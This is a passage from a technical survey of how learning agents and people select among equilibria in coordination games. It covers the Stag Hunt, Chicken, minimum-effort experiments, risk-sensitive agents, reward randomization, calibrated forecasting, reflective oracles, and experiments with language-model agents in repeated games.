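2. A hunter whose signal is 0.95 thinks there is a 28% chance that its partner's signal is above 1, in which case the partner will hunt hare. So it puts *q* at no more than 72%. At that signal, stag requires *q* above 98%, so this hunter hunts hare too. The same reasoning covers every signal down to about 0.86.
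3. Both hunters can work this out. Each now knows that its partner hunts hare at any signal above 0.86, which makes hare the better choice for signals down to about 0.74, and so on.
4. The boundary keeps falling as long as a hunter exactly at the boundary prefers hare. Such a hunter thinks its partner's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so *q* is at most 1/2. It prefers hare as long as (2 + *θ*)/3 is above 1/2, which means until the boundary reaches −0.5.
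5. The same argument runs upwards from the signals below −2, where stag is certainly better, and it also stops at −0.5.

The only strategy left is to hunt stag if the signal is below −0.5 and hare if it is above. In the original Stag Hunt, *θ* is 0, so with small errors both hunters see signals well above −0.5 and hunt hare. At the boundary, the two losses from deviating are equal, so the hunters play whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. The boundary stays at −0.5 however small the errors are, although the reasoning takes more steps when they are smaller.

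The argument works only if the errors are private. If both hunters saw the same signal, each would know what the other had seen, and for a wide range of signals they could coordinate on either animal. Each hunter also has to follow a long chain of inferences and trust its partner to do the same.

In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025), a large population repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky action, and the risky action has a higher payoff if more people took it in the previous period. Everyone is also privately learning about a fixed part of the payoff. Each period of play replaces one step of reasoning in the argument above. Carlsson and van Damme's model is the special case in which everyone receives a single signal at the start.

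A theoretical result shows that a population ends up taking the risk-dominant action if and only if people learn slowly enough. Specifically, precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's remaining uncertainty, must grow more slowly than the square of time. Receiving one new independent signal per period meets this condition because precision then grows in proportion to time. If people instead meet at random and pool everything they know, precision grows much faster, and an early shock such as a wave of bank withdrawals can sustain itself.

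In the hunters' calculation, errors of up to 0.1 moved the boundary by a little over 0.1 per step. If the errors shrink too quickly from one period to the next, the steps shrink with them, and the boundary can stop before it reaches −0.5. The group's history then still affects where it ends up.

### The minimum-effort experiments

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested how people choose among conventions in a game related to the Stag Hunt. Each member of a group chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest level anyone chose. In dollars, it was

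0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each person earns the most by matching the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven strict equilibria, one at each effort level. If everyone chooses 7, each person earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

The large groups had 14 to 16 members and played ten rounds. After each round, members saw the lowest effort anyone had chosen. In the first round, about a third of the subjects chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. But the lowest effort fell to 1 in all seven groups within a few rounds, and by the tenth round nearly three quarters of the subjects chose 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, most people chose 7, but effort collapsed again after they restored the cost.

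Pairs did much better. Most pairs who stayed together for the whole session settled on 7. When the experimenters reshuffled partners every round, choices stayed scattered.

Group size matters here because a single low choice spoils the result for everybody. Suppose a person considers only efforts 1 and 7, and thinks each of the others will independently choose 7 with the same probability. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose it. This requires 50% confidence in the partner in a pair, but 95% confidence in each of the other 14 people in a group of 15.

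Counting mistakes leads to a similar conclusion. In a group of 15, one person's mistake can break an agreement on level 7, but about 14 people have to make a mistake to raise the group from level 1. In a pair, one mistake is enough to cause a move in either direction. Risk dominance doesn't favour either level in a pair, because a player who deviates alone loses $0.60 at both, so the pairs' success doesn't contradict risk dominance.

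These experiments show the stage before a convention settles, when people respond to what they have just seen. In a group of 15, someone is likely to start low, and the others then follow that person down. The experiments don't test the theory of rare mistakes, because ten rounds are far too few for a group to leave a settled convention by accident.

### Agents that seek or avoid risk

The results so far concern agents that maximise average payoffs. Designers of artificial agents can change that objective, as well as how the agents explore, what rewards they train on and how much they remember. Each of these choices can change the convention a group reaches.

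Mohammadi and colleagues study agents that value a gamble *R* at

(1/*β*) log E[*e*^(*βR*)],

where E stands for the average. When *β* is zero, this is the ordinary average. A positive *β* puts extra weight on high payoffs and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative *β* puts extra weight on low ones and makes it risk-averse. The whole group shares the same *β*. One randomly chosen agent revises at a time, usually to its best reply by this measure and occasionally by mistake.

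Changing *β* moves the share of stag hunters at which hunting stag becomes worthwhile. The table applies their formula to the running Stag Hunt example with 12 hunters and equally likely mistakes.

| *β* | Share hunting stag needed | Mistakes to leave hare | Mistakes to leave stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 88% | 11 | 2 |
| 0 | 67% | 8 | 4 |
| 0.28 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 5 | 8 |

When *β* is above about 0.28, stag becomes the convention that survives rare mistakes. An agent with *β* at that threshold values an even gamble between 4 and 0 at about 2.5, although the gamble's average payoff is 2. Under logit choice, the switch to stag happens at a higher *β*, about 0.42.

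Mohammadi and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one such switching point when the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, the one whose action has the better worst case. Hare is the maximin choice here because its lowest payoff is 2, while stag's is 0. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, agents select it whatever their attitude to risk. With more than two actions, the proofs cover only the extremes of risk attitude, and only when mistakes are equally likely. Agents that are risk-seeking enough select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and agents that are risk-averse enough select the maximin one if its advantage is clear enough.

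These theorems apply to large groups in which mistakes are vanishingly rare. The closer *β* is to the switching point, the larger the group may need to be, and the theorems give no upper limit on the waiting time.

They also ran a simulation of two populations of 100 agents with conflicting preferences, as in the Battle of the Sexes. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the equilibrium it preferred, and the change happened close to the point the theory predicted. But each run had only 1,500 revisions and a mistake rate of about 0.005%, so more than nine in ten runs would have contained no mistakes. The simulation therefore shows that risk attitudes affect which convention a group reaches from an even start, but it does little to test how groups leave a convention once they have settled on it.

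In the laboratory experiment on coordination games described earlier, people's choices followed their beliefs about their opponents, and their risk attitudes did not explain those choices. The theorems are more useful for designing agents than for explaining what people do.

### Training on altered rewards

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, start from the same difficulty as the gradient learners above. They prove an upper limit on the chance that two such learners, starting at random, reach the stag equilibrium. Let *ε* now be the loss from leaving stag alone divided by the loss from leaving hare alone. The limit is

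(2*ε* + *ε*²)/(1 + 2*ε* + *ε*²).

In the tested versions, two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone hare hunter gets 3, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter takes a loss. If that loss is 100, *ε* is 1/101 and the limit is about 2%. The true chance for exact gradient learners is lower, about 0.02%, because the limit includes every start in which at least one of the two is confident enough to hunt stag.

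Their remedy is to train on different payoffs first. They draw many random payoff tables, train a pair of agents on each, and score all the pairs in the original game. They keep the best pair and continue its training with the original payoffs. If hunting stag was easy to learn under some of the random tables, at least one pair will already be doing it before this final training. Since hunting stag together is an equilibrium of the original game, further training gives them no incentive to stop.

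Tang and colleagues prove that with *N* random payoff tables, whose entries are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of finding the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*. With ten tables, the chance is at least 99.4%, however harsh the original game is.

A simpler change is to give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. In the Stag Hunt example, two stag hunters would then get 8 each, a mismatched pair 3 each and two hare hunters 4 each. Hunting stag would be the better choice whenever the partner does so with probability above 1/6, rather than 2/3, so it would become risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Tang and colleagues treated this change as a special case of their method and found that it was not enough in their more complex games.

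The evidence for those games comes only from simulations. In one, two agents move around a five-by-five grid with apples and a monster. An agent gains 2 for an apple, gains 5 if both agents catch the monster together, and loses 2 if it meets the monster alone. Agents trained with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's network towards actions that brought more reward, settled on a less rewarding strategy, even with several standard aids to exploration. With randomised rewards, the agents learned to meet first and then approach the monster side by side.

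They also used a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can surround prey together, but the larger one can then eat its partner. The figures are average rewards over three training runs.

| | Losing mass costs the player | Losing mass costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary runs, best kept | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary training with an exploration bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
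| Randomised rewards and further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The improvement was modest under the first set of rules, where some ordinary training runs also found cooperation. It was large under the second set, where ordinary training never did. But part of that gain came from agents taking turns letting each other eat them, which rewards the eater and carries no penalty for the one eaten. This is a kind of cooperation, but it results as much from that gap in the scoring as from trust between the agents.

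The method searches for a good convention from outside, so someone has to control both agents' training, know how to score the outcomes and be able to deploy the chosen pair together. It doesn't help an agent that must learn on its own alongside an unfamiliar agent.

### Exploring when dissatisfied

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, have agents explore more often when they expect lower payoffs. Each agent holds a belief about how the others play and chooses a near-best reply to it. After a long stretch of play, it sometimes tests whether the others' actions fit the belief. If they don't, it draws a new belief at random. If they do, it usually keeps the belief, but with probability *ξ*^*u* it explores by drawing a new one anyway, where *ξ* is a small number and *u* is the payoff it expects.

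In the running Stag Hunt with *ξ* = 0.1, a hunter that tests its belief explores with probability about 0.0001 in the stag convention and 0.01 in the hare convention. Once one hunter changes its behaviour, the other's belief no longer fits what it sees. Both may then keep drawing new beliefs until they happen on a pair that matches their play, which could be at either equilibrium. Because one explorer can unsettle everyone, the outcome now depends on how often somebody is dissatisfied enough to explore rather than on how many hunters err together, and such exploration is much rarer when both hunt stag.

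Yang and Wu prove that as *ξ* goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria where the worst-off player does as well as possible. The theorem holds for any finite game if the agents play near-exact best replies, run accurate tests based on enough observations, and have some chance of drawing any belief from a fine enough grid of possible beliefs.

This rule has the same structure as the example in which well-fed hunters err less often. The designer makes use of Bergin and Lipman's objection to the theory of mistakes by choosing exploration rates that favour the desired equilibrium.

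In Chicken, the same rule would favour the mixed equilibrium, where each driver averages 22.5. In either pure equilibrium, the driver who always swerves gets 0 and has more reason to explore. Gradient learners, by contrast, leave the mixed equilibrium and settle into unequal roles.

An agent can also turn the rule to its own advantage by being slightly harder to satisfy, as long as the other agent does not do the same. In a Battle of the Sexes where the worse-off player gets 1 at either event, the two events are equally stable. But if one player explores as though its payoff were 0.1 lower than it is, the players end up spending nearly all their time at that player's favourite event.

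### Longer memories

In many games, unlike the Stag Hunt, the best outcome is not an equilibrium of a single round, and agents can sustain it only if they remember what happened and respond to it. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the testing rule to repeated games in which agents remember a fixed number of past public signals.

With the other settings unchanged, remembering one more round provably never lowers the payoff that the worst-off agent expects at the selected equilibrium. If agents use different exploration rules, the guarantee applies instead to the lowest payoff after each rule has rescaled it. Agents with longer memories can copy any equilibrium of agents with shorter ones by ignoring the oldest signal. Equivalents of all the old equilibria therefore remain available, perhaps with some new ones, and the learning rule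 picks the best of them by its own standard. The result does not guarantee any improvement, and in the Stag Hunt there would be essentially none to gain, because 4 is the highest payoff in the table.

Their main application is to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. If each firm maximises its own profit in every round, they produce more than would be best for them jointly. Firms that remember past rounds can tacitly agree to produce less. If one exceeds its share, they can punish it by returning to competitive output for a while.

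Suppose each firm earns 10 a round when all show restraint and 8 when they compete, while a firm that cheats earns 13 once. Cheating gains a firm 3 and each round of punishment costs it 2, so one round of punishment won't deter a patient firm, but two will. The firms therefore need to remember at least two rounds.

Wang and Wu prove that, under some settings of the learning rule, every stochastically stable outcome gives even the worst-off firm more than the lowest competitive profit. This holds if firms have long enough memories, care enough about future profits and can observe each other's output accurately enough. If the firms are also identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could all earn by producing equal amounts, a convention that is best for the firms but bad for their customers. The exploration rule leads the firms there without anyone programming them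 to maximise joint profit, because firms earning less are more likely to abandon their current strategy.

These theorems rely on the same strong assumptions about the learners. The firms must know the payoff rules well enough to compute long-run best replies, keep their strategies fixed during the same stretches of play, and be able to restart the game to gather data. The number of possible histories also grows rapidly with memory length, so the conditions that favour collusion make learning harder in practice.

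## Agents that forecast one another

Fictitious play is the oldest rule for playing a best reply to a forecast. The agent expects the other agent to take each action as often as it has in the past. George Brown proposed the rule in 1951, and Duffy and Hopkins used a noisy version in their analysis of market entry.

### Right on average and still crashing

Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly using fictitious play. Each goes straight if it forecasts a probability below 1/4 that the other will go straight, and otherwise swerves. Each starts as though it had already seen the other swerve once.

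| Round | Each driver's forecast | What both do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | go straight | −30 |
| 2 | 50% | swerve | 30 |
| 3 | 33% | swerve | 30 |
| 4 | 25% | swerve | 30 |
| 5 | 20% | go straight | −30 |
| 6 | 33% | swerve | 30 |
| 7 | 29% | swerve | 30 |
| 8 | 25% | swerve | 30 |
| 9 | 22% | go straight | −30 |

The drivers begin with the same forecast and see the same history, so they always act alike. They crash every fourth round and earn 15 on average. If they went straight just as often but independently of each other, they would average 22.5. Either driver would also have averaged 22.5 by always swerving or always going straight, if the other's moves had stayed the same.

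Each driver's forecast approaches 25%, which is exactly how often the other driver goes straight. But fictitious play ignores the order of past moves, so neither driver notices that the other goes straight every fourth round, or that they both do so in the same rounds.

With gradient learning, any difference between the two drivers grows until they separate, but fictitious play can keep them making the same moves even when they start with different forecasts. Suppose one starts at 10% and the other at 20%, and each treats its starting forecast as worth one observation. Their forecasts are then always on the same side of 25%, and they crash every fourth round forever. If they start at 20% and 30%, they separate at once. The driver with the lower forecast goes straight and the other swerves, which lowers the first driver's forecast and raises the second's.

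Making the same choice at the same time does no harm in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters with the same forecast choose the same animal, which makes both more confident in that choice.

### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which it gives a 30% chance of rain. Suppose the forecaster chooses from a finite list of probabilities. Let *N*(*p*) be the number of rounds among the first *t* in which it announced *p*, and *f*(*p*) the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. Calibration requires that

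Σ (*N*(*p*)/*t*) × |*f*(*p*) − *p*|,

summed over all the probabilities on the list, goes to zero as *t* grows.

The drivers' forecasts look accurate only if those just below 1/4 are grouped with those just above. The other driver went straight in every round with a forecast below 1/4 and in none of the others. The 1/4 threshold matters because a driver changes its action there.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if both agents make calibrated forecasts and play best replies to them, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The proof has four main steps, shown here for Chicken:

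1. Record how often each of the four joint actions has occurred so far. These frequencies always lie between 0 and 1, so along some sequence of rounds they approach a limit. The aim is to show that any such limit is a correlated equilibrium.
2. Take the rounds in which A went straight. A does this only when its forecast for B is at most 1/4, because otherwise swerving would be better.
3. Calibration means that in the rounds with any given forecast, B went straight about as often as A predicted. A's action depends only on its forecast, so this also holds within the rounds in which A went straight.
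4. Average over all the forecasts that led A to go straight. An average of numbers no greater than 1/4 is itself no greater than 1/4. Going straight was therefore a best reply to what B did, on average, in the rounds when A went straight.

The same argument applies to swerving and to B, so neither player would gain by disobeying, and the limit is a correlated equilibrium. Step 4 works in games with more actions because expected payoffs are linear in the forecast, so an action that is a best reply to each of several forecasts is also a best reply to their average.

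A forecaster sometimes has to randomise to stay calibrated. If the other agent could foresee the forecast, it could go straight whenever the forecast probability of its going straight was below one half and swerve otherwise, making every forecast badly wrong. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between nearby forecasts, as long as the other agent can't foresee the choice.

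Calibration rules out the lockstep pattern, but it doesn't guarantee good payoffs. Among the correlated equilibria of Chicken that treat the two drivers alike, the best gives each driver 26 and the worst about 12.9, which is less than the 15 they get in lockstep. In the worst one, they crash in one round out of seven and take different actions in the other six.

Calibration also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Foster and Vohra proved a converse, that for each correlated equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting rule leads the players to it. One pair of well-calibrated drivers could therefore settle into lasting roles while another pair mixes randomly, depending on how they forecast.

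### Forecasters that run a market

A logical inductor is an idealised forecaster that runs an internal market, where programs called traders buy and sell contracts on statements such as "the other driver goes straight on day 100". The inductor uses the prices as its probabilities and sets them so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the forecasts were regularly wrong on even-numbered days, for example, a trader could keep profiting from the error, so such errors eventually disappear.

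Foster and Vohra's proof can be adapted to agents that use logical inductors. Each agent assigns a probability to every joint action. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, except on a vanishing share of days when it explores. The traders in a logical inductor can't respond to a sharp boundary between forecasts, so the adapted proof groups the forecasts into overlapping cells with blurred edges.

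The proof also assumes that an agent's own move does not change its forecast of the other's move. Suppose A expects B to swerve if A goes straight, and to go straight if A swerves. A then compares its two actions using different forecasts, and the action it chooses may not be a best reply to what B does. In the adaptation, the assumption is expected to hold between inductors of similar strength, but this is not proved for any particular pair. The assumption is false for two copies of one deterministic program with the same history, because each copy's move reveals the other's.

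The assumption can also fail when one forecaster is much stronger than the other. In a slightly modified game of matching pennies, B wins if the coins match, while A gets 1 if they differ and 0.01 if both show heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents mix in roughly equal proportions and A averages about 0.50. But suppose B can work out which action A currently rates highest, though not when A will explore.

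If A usually played tails, B would predict this and also play tails, leaving A with nothing. A can fool B only by exploring, which it does less and less often. A therefore does best to play heads nearly always, and B matches it. Over time, about 1% of A's occasional plays of tails are explorations that fool B, so tails earns A 0.01 on average, the same as heads. A expects B to play heads if A plays heads, and to play tails with 99% probability if A plays tails. The agents settle on both playing heads, which is not a correlated equilibrium, because A would gain by switching to tails if B's move stayed the same.

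In Chicken, the starting state of the market can decide how the agents coordinate. Suppose A's inductor contains a trader with a very large budget that pushes down the expected payoff of swerving on even-numbered days. B's inductor contains a similar trader for odd-numbered days. At first these traders make A go straight on even days and B go straight on odd days. Each inductor learns the other agent's pattern, and each agent starts to swerve on the days the other goes straight.

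The alternation probably continues after the traders have run out of money. If A explores by going straight on an odd day, it crashes, which confirms that it should swerve on odd days. The calendar works like the traffic light that always shows one green and one red, and each driver averages 20. Alternation is an equilibrium of the repeated game, though it isn't one of the three Nash equilibria of a single round.

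The author calls this argument sketchy and the example contrived, and has no proof that inductors usually develop such habits. Still, the example illustrates how a temporary bias can produce a convention that outlasts it. By the same reasoning, if a trader had pushed A to go straight every day, the two drivers would have settled into lasting roles.

### The regress of mutual prediction

An agent using fictitious play treats the other agent's moves as data. A more sophisticated agent might account for the fact that the other is forecasting too. But then agent A must predict the move of agent B, which depends on B's prediction of A, which depends on A's prediction of B, and so on.

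Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave each agent a prior over the other's entire strategy for the repeated game, meaning what the other will do after every possible history. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains why this makes sense even when the other agent is learning. Agent B's prior, update rule and rule for choosing actions together determine how it will respond to any history, so agent A can treat B's strategy as fixed and try to discover it, even though B's behaviour keeps changing.

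Kalai and Lehrer's main condition, called a grain of truth, is that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If the agents also update by Bayes' rule and play best replies that take future payoffs into account, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A grain of truth limits how often an agent can be badly surprised. Suppose A gives B's true strategy a prior probability of 1/1,000, and that strategy never randomises. The probability that A assigned in advance to B's sequence of actions so far can then never fall below 1/1,000. Each time B takes an action to which A gave a probability of 50% or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most nine times, however long they play.

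The lockstep drivers' beliefs did not contain a grain of truth. Fictitious play is equivalent to Bayesian updating by an agent that believes the other driver goes straight with a fixed but unknown probability, independently in each round. Such an agent gives zero probability to a driver who always goes straight every fourth round.

Agents' priors can also determine their roles. Suppose each driver believes that the other either always goes straight or always swerves. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B always goes straight, while B thinks there is a 40% chance that A does. In the first round, A expects a payoff of 26 from going straight and 24 from swerving, so it goes straight. B expects 12 from going straight and 18 from swerving, so it swerves. Each is now certain which kind of driver it faces, and they repeat these moves forever. This outcome is consistent with both priors, and A gets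 the better role because the priors differ.

If both drivers start out believing there is a 20% chance that the other always goes straight, both go straight and crash. Each then concludes that the other always goes straight, so both swerve in the second round. Neither had considered a driver who goes straight once and then swerves, so they can't use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after that round. Each driver had considered only two simple strategies, but the best response to them was a more complicated one.

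Adding the missing strategy to the priors changes the best replies, which may again be missing from the new priors. Kalai and Lehrer gave a set of strategies that avoids this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a particular round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes the strategy of cooperating for as long as the other player does. One of these strategies is a best reply to any belief about which of them the other agent is using. If both agents are confident enough that the other will keep cooperating, they cooperate forever. Otherwise, they eventually start defecting and do so forever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, and the priors determine which one the agents reach.

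Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed roughly that if each agent can learn to predict a wide and varied enough range of strategies, its own best reply falls outside the range that the other can predict. The game of matching pennies illustrates why. One player wants to match the other's choice, and the other wants to differ. If neither randomised and both learned to predict each other perfectly, the first would always match and the second would always differ, which is impossible.

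According to Kang, Norman (2022) found a weaker requirement that avoids the contradiction in Nachbar's result in many games, but not in a class that includes matching pennies. Nachbar's result requires agents to choose well after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Norman requires them only to predict and reply well along the path that play actually takes.

### Reflective oracles

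A general solution needs a set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a set that contains every strategy a computer program could carry out, along with optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the set. It builds on *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). The 2024 paper, which shares two authors with the 2016 one, reports that the earlier version did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

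Both papers use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. A program can query the oracle to check whether another program produces a given output with probability above some number *p*, even if the other program also queries the oracle. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

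The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and does the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

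The drivers in Chicken can use the same device. Suppose each asks whether the other goes straight with probability above 1/4. It swerves if the answer is "yes" and goes straight if the answer is "no". The oracle's answers are consistent in three cases:

- The answer about A is "yes" and the answer about B is "no", so A goes straight and B swerves.
- The answer about A is "no" and the answer about B is "yes", so B goes straight and A swerves.
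- Both drivers go straight with probability exactly 1/4, because each receives "no" a quarter of the time.

These are the three Nash equilibria of the game. A reflective oracle is a complete set of consistent answers, so any particular oracle already contains one of the three before either driver consults it. The drivers reach that equilibrium because they both consult the same oracle. An equally valid oracle could have reversed their roles. Wyeth and colleagues likewise describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other, one that all of them know.

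If both drivers run exactly the same program, their queries about each other are identical, so the oracle must return the same probabilities for both. Only the mixed equilibrium is then possible. For the drivers to get different roles, their programs would have to differ, for example by a label. In the Stag Hunt, identical programs are compatible with all three equilibria, so the oracle's answers can lead both players to hunt stag or both to hunt hare.

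In the results of Wyeth and colleagues, the agents still have to learn, because they start out uncertain about each other's strategies. In a known repeated game, Bayesian agents with beliefs over the set of strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium can be mixed, even though a Bayesian agent need not randomise. If the agents don't know the game either, they can converge by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as though it were true. But all the agents depend on the same oracle, in addition to any prior they may share.

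No computer could run these agents exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that approach the right answer but can't in general tell how close it is. They describe their use of computability theory as a conceptual tool. The result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible for a very large set of strategies, but it doesn't explain how two separately built agents would come to share an oracle.

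### Agents that predict themselves

Classical forecasting agents predict everything except their own actions, which they treat as free choices. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that also predict their own actions. Each agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that contain both itself and the other agents, so its own actions can be evidence about what the others will do.

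An agent can reasonably use its own choice to predict another agent's when the two are similar. They may be copies of the same base model, or may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. An agent that notices it is about to cooperate can then expect the other to cooperate too.

Suppose an agent believes that, whatever it chooses, the other agent will choose the same with probability *m*. In Chicken, going straight has an expected payoff of 40 − 70*m* and swerving has one of 30*m*, so the agent swerves if *m* is above 40%. In the Stag Hunt, it hunts stag if *m* is above 60%. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and −5 for the cooperator if only one defects, it cooperates if *m* is above 77%.

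Two agents certain that they are copies of each other would both swerve in Chicken and earn 30 each, more than the 26 they could earn with the best traffic light. But swerving together is not a Nash equilibrium of a single round, and neither is mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Seeing each other as copies stops the agents from taking different roles in Chicken and leads them to the convention both prefer in the Stag Hunt.

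There is a long-standing dispute over whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, a causal reasoner would defect. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that imagines choosing differently should hold fixed the other agent's action or the similarity between them.

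Meulemans and colleagues' main convergence result shows that, assuming a grain of truth, embedded agents end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best reply given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that the agent never takes. If two drivers always swerve, the history fits the belief "the other will do whatever I do" and the belief "the other always swerves" equally well, so which one an agent holds depends on its prior. An agent with the second belief would go straight, expecting a payoff of 40.

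Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring simple universes leads an agent to expect some similarity between agents, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They again use reflective oracles to ensure that the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe a nonzero probability.

### Reasonably reasoning agents

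Kang argues that existing language models can approach Nash equilibria in repeated games without special training. Kang replaces exact best replies with a rule meant to be closer to how language models behave. At each point, the agent samples one hypothesis about the other agent's strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to it.

Sampling lowers the agent's expected payoff only slightly once the agent is nearly certain. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. This limit is 0.18 when the agent gives one hypothesis 90% probability and another 10%, and about 0.02 when it gives them 99% and 1%.

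Kang calls an agent reasonably reasoning if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its choices eventually become nearly optimal given those beliefs. If such agents also learn to predict the path of play, the theorem guarantees that from some round onwards their play stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. To show that agents using the sampling rule qualify, Kang assumes that each considers a finite list of strategies that includes the other's true one. Kang also assumes that observed play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that calls for a different reply than the true strategy does.

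Whether the theorem covers a game depends on two payoffs for each player: the most the player can get when the others try to minimize its payoff, and the most it can get by committing to a single action when the others choose their own best replies. The theorem excludes games in which the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. In Chicken, the two payoffs are 0 and 40, and in the Stag Hunt they are 2 and 4, so the theorem covers both games. It doesn't cover matching pennies, where the payoffs are 1/2 and 0 if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

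The guarantee is only that play will approach some Nash equilibrium. It doesn't determine which one or limit how long this will take, and a repeated game can have an enormous number of equilibria. In repeated Chicken, patient drivers can sustain lasting roles, alternation, or swerving together under the threat of retaliation. By a standard result called the folk theorem, they can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 0.

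Kang also studies agents that look only one round ahead. Each agent predicts the other's next action and replies to it, a method called social chain of thought. If every agent does this deterministically and has a grain of truth, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Without the grain of truth they may never reach one, as with the lockstep drivers, who also predict and reply one round at a time.

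To test the theory, Kang had two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five repeated games:

- **Battle of the Sexes:** the players want to meet but prefer different events.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the payoffs are the ones used above.
- **Promotion:** two firms choose between regular prices, a promotion and a price war. They can cooperate by taking turns to run promotions.
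- **Samaritan:** a helper decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work.
- **Lemons:** a seller chooses high or low quality, and a buyer decides whether to buy without knowing which.

The model either answered directly, predicted its opponent's next action before choosing its own, or used the sampling rule. Under the sampling rule, the model picked a strategy from a list to describe its opponent, and a program simulated possible replies to find the best one. Each combination of game and method had 20 matches.

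Kang measured success in two ways. The broad measure counts a round if the two actions fit either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The narrow measure counts a round only if the actions fit the cooperative equilibrium specified in the prompt. The table gives the results for rounds 161 to 180 in games where the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations. The noise was large enough to reverse about one in four comparisons between the closest payoffs.

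| | Any equilibrium, one-step prediction | Any equilibrium, sampling rule | Specified equilibrium, one-step prediction | Specified equilibrium, sampling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 95% | 99.8% | 0% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 98% | 98% | 0% | 71.2% |
| Promotion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 96.2% | 0% | 81% |
| Lemons | 98.5% | 82.5% | 0% | 73.8% |

One-step prediction usually led to some equilibrium but never to the specified one, which the sampling rule reached in most rounds. This supports Kang's claim that agents need to plan ahead to follow an equilibrium that depends on future rewards and punishments. Without either aid, the model scored between 0% and 60% on the broad measure and at most 5% on the narrow one.

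When the players knew their payoffs, both aided methods did well on the broad measure. The unaided model's results varied more. It scored 0% in the promotion game in one set of matches and 100% in another, where the prompt contained more information about possible strategies and the length of the game was uncertain. Whether it reaches an equilibrium therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

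These experiments provide little evidence about which equilibrium the agents would choose for themselves. On the broad measure, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as much as mutual cooperation, and either player's preferred event counts equally in the Battle of the Sexes. For the narrow measure, Kang chose the equilibrium and described it in the prompt. Kang says this deliberately reduces the problem of choosing a plan, in order to test whether the model can carry out a given plan once it has favourable beliefs about the other player.

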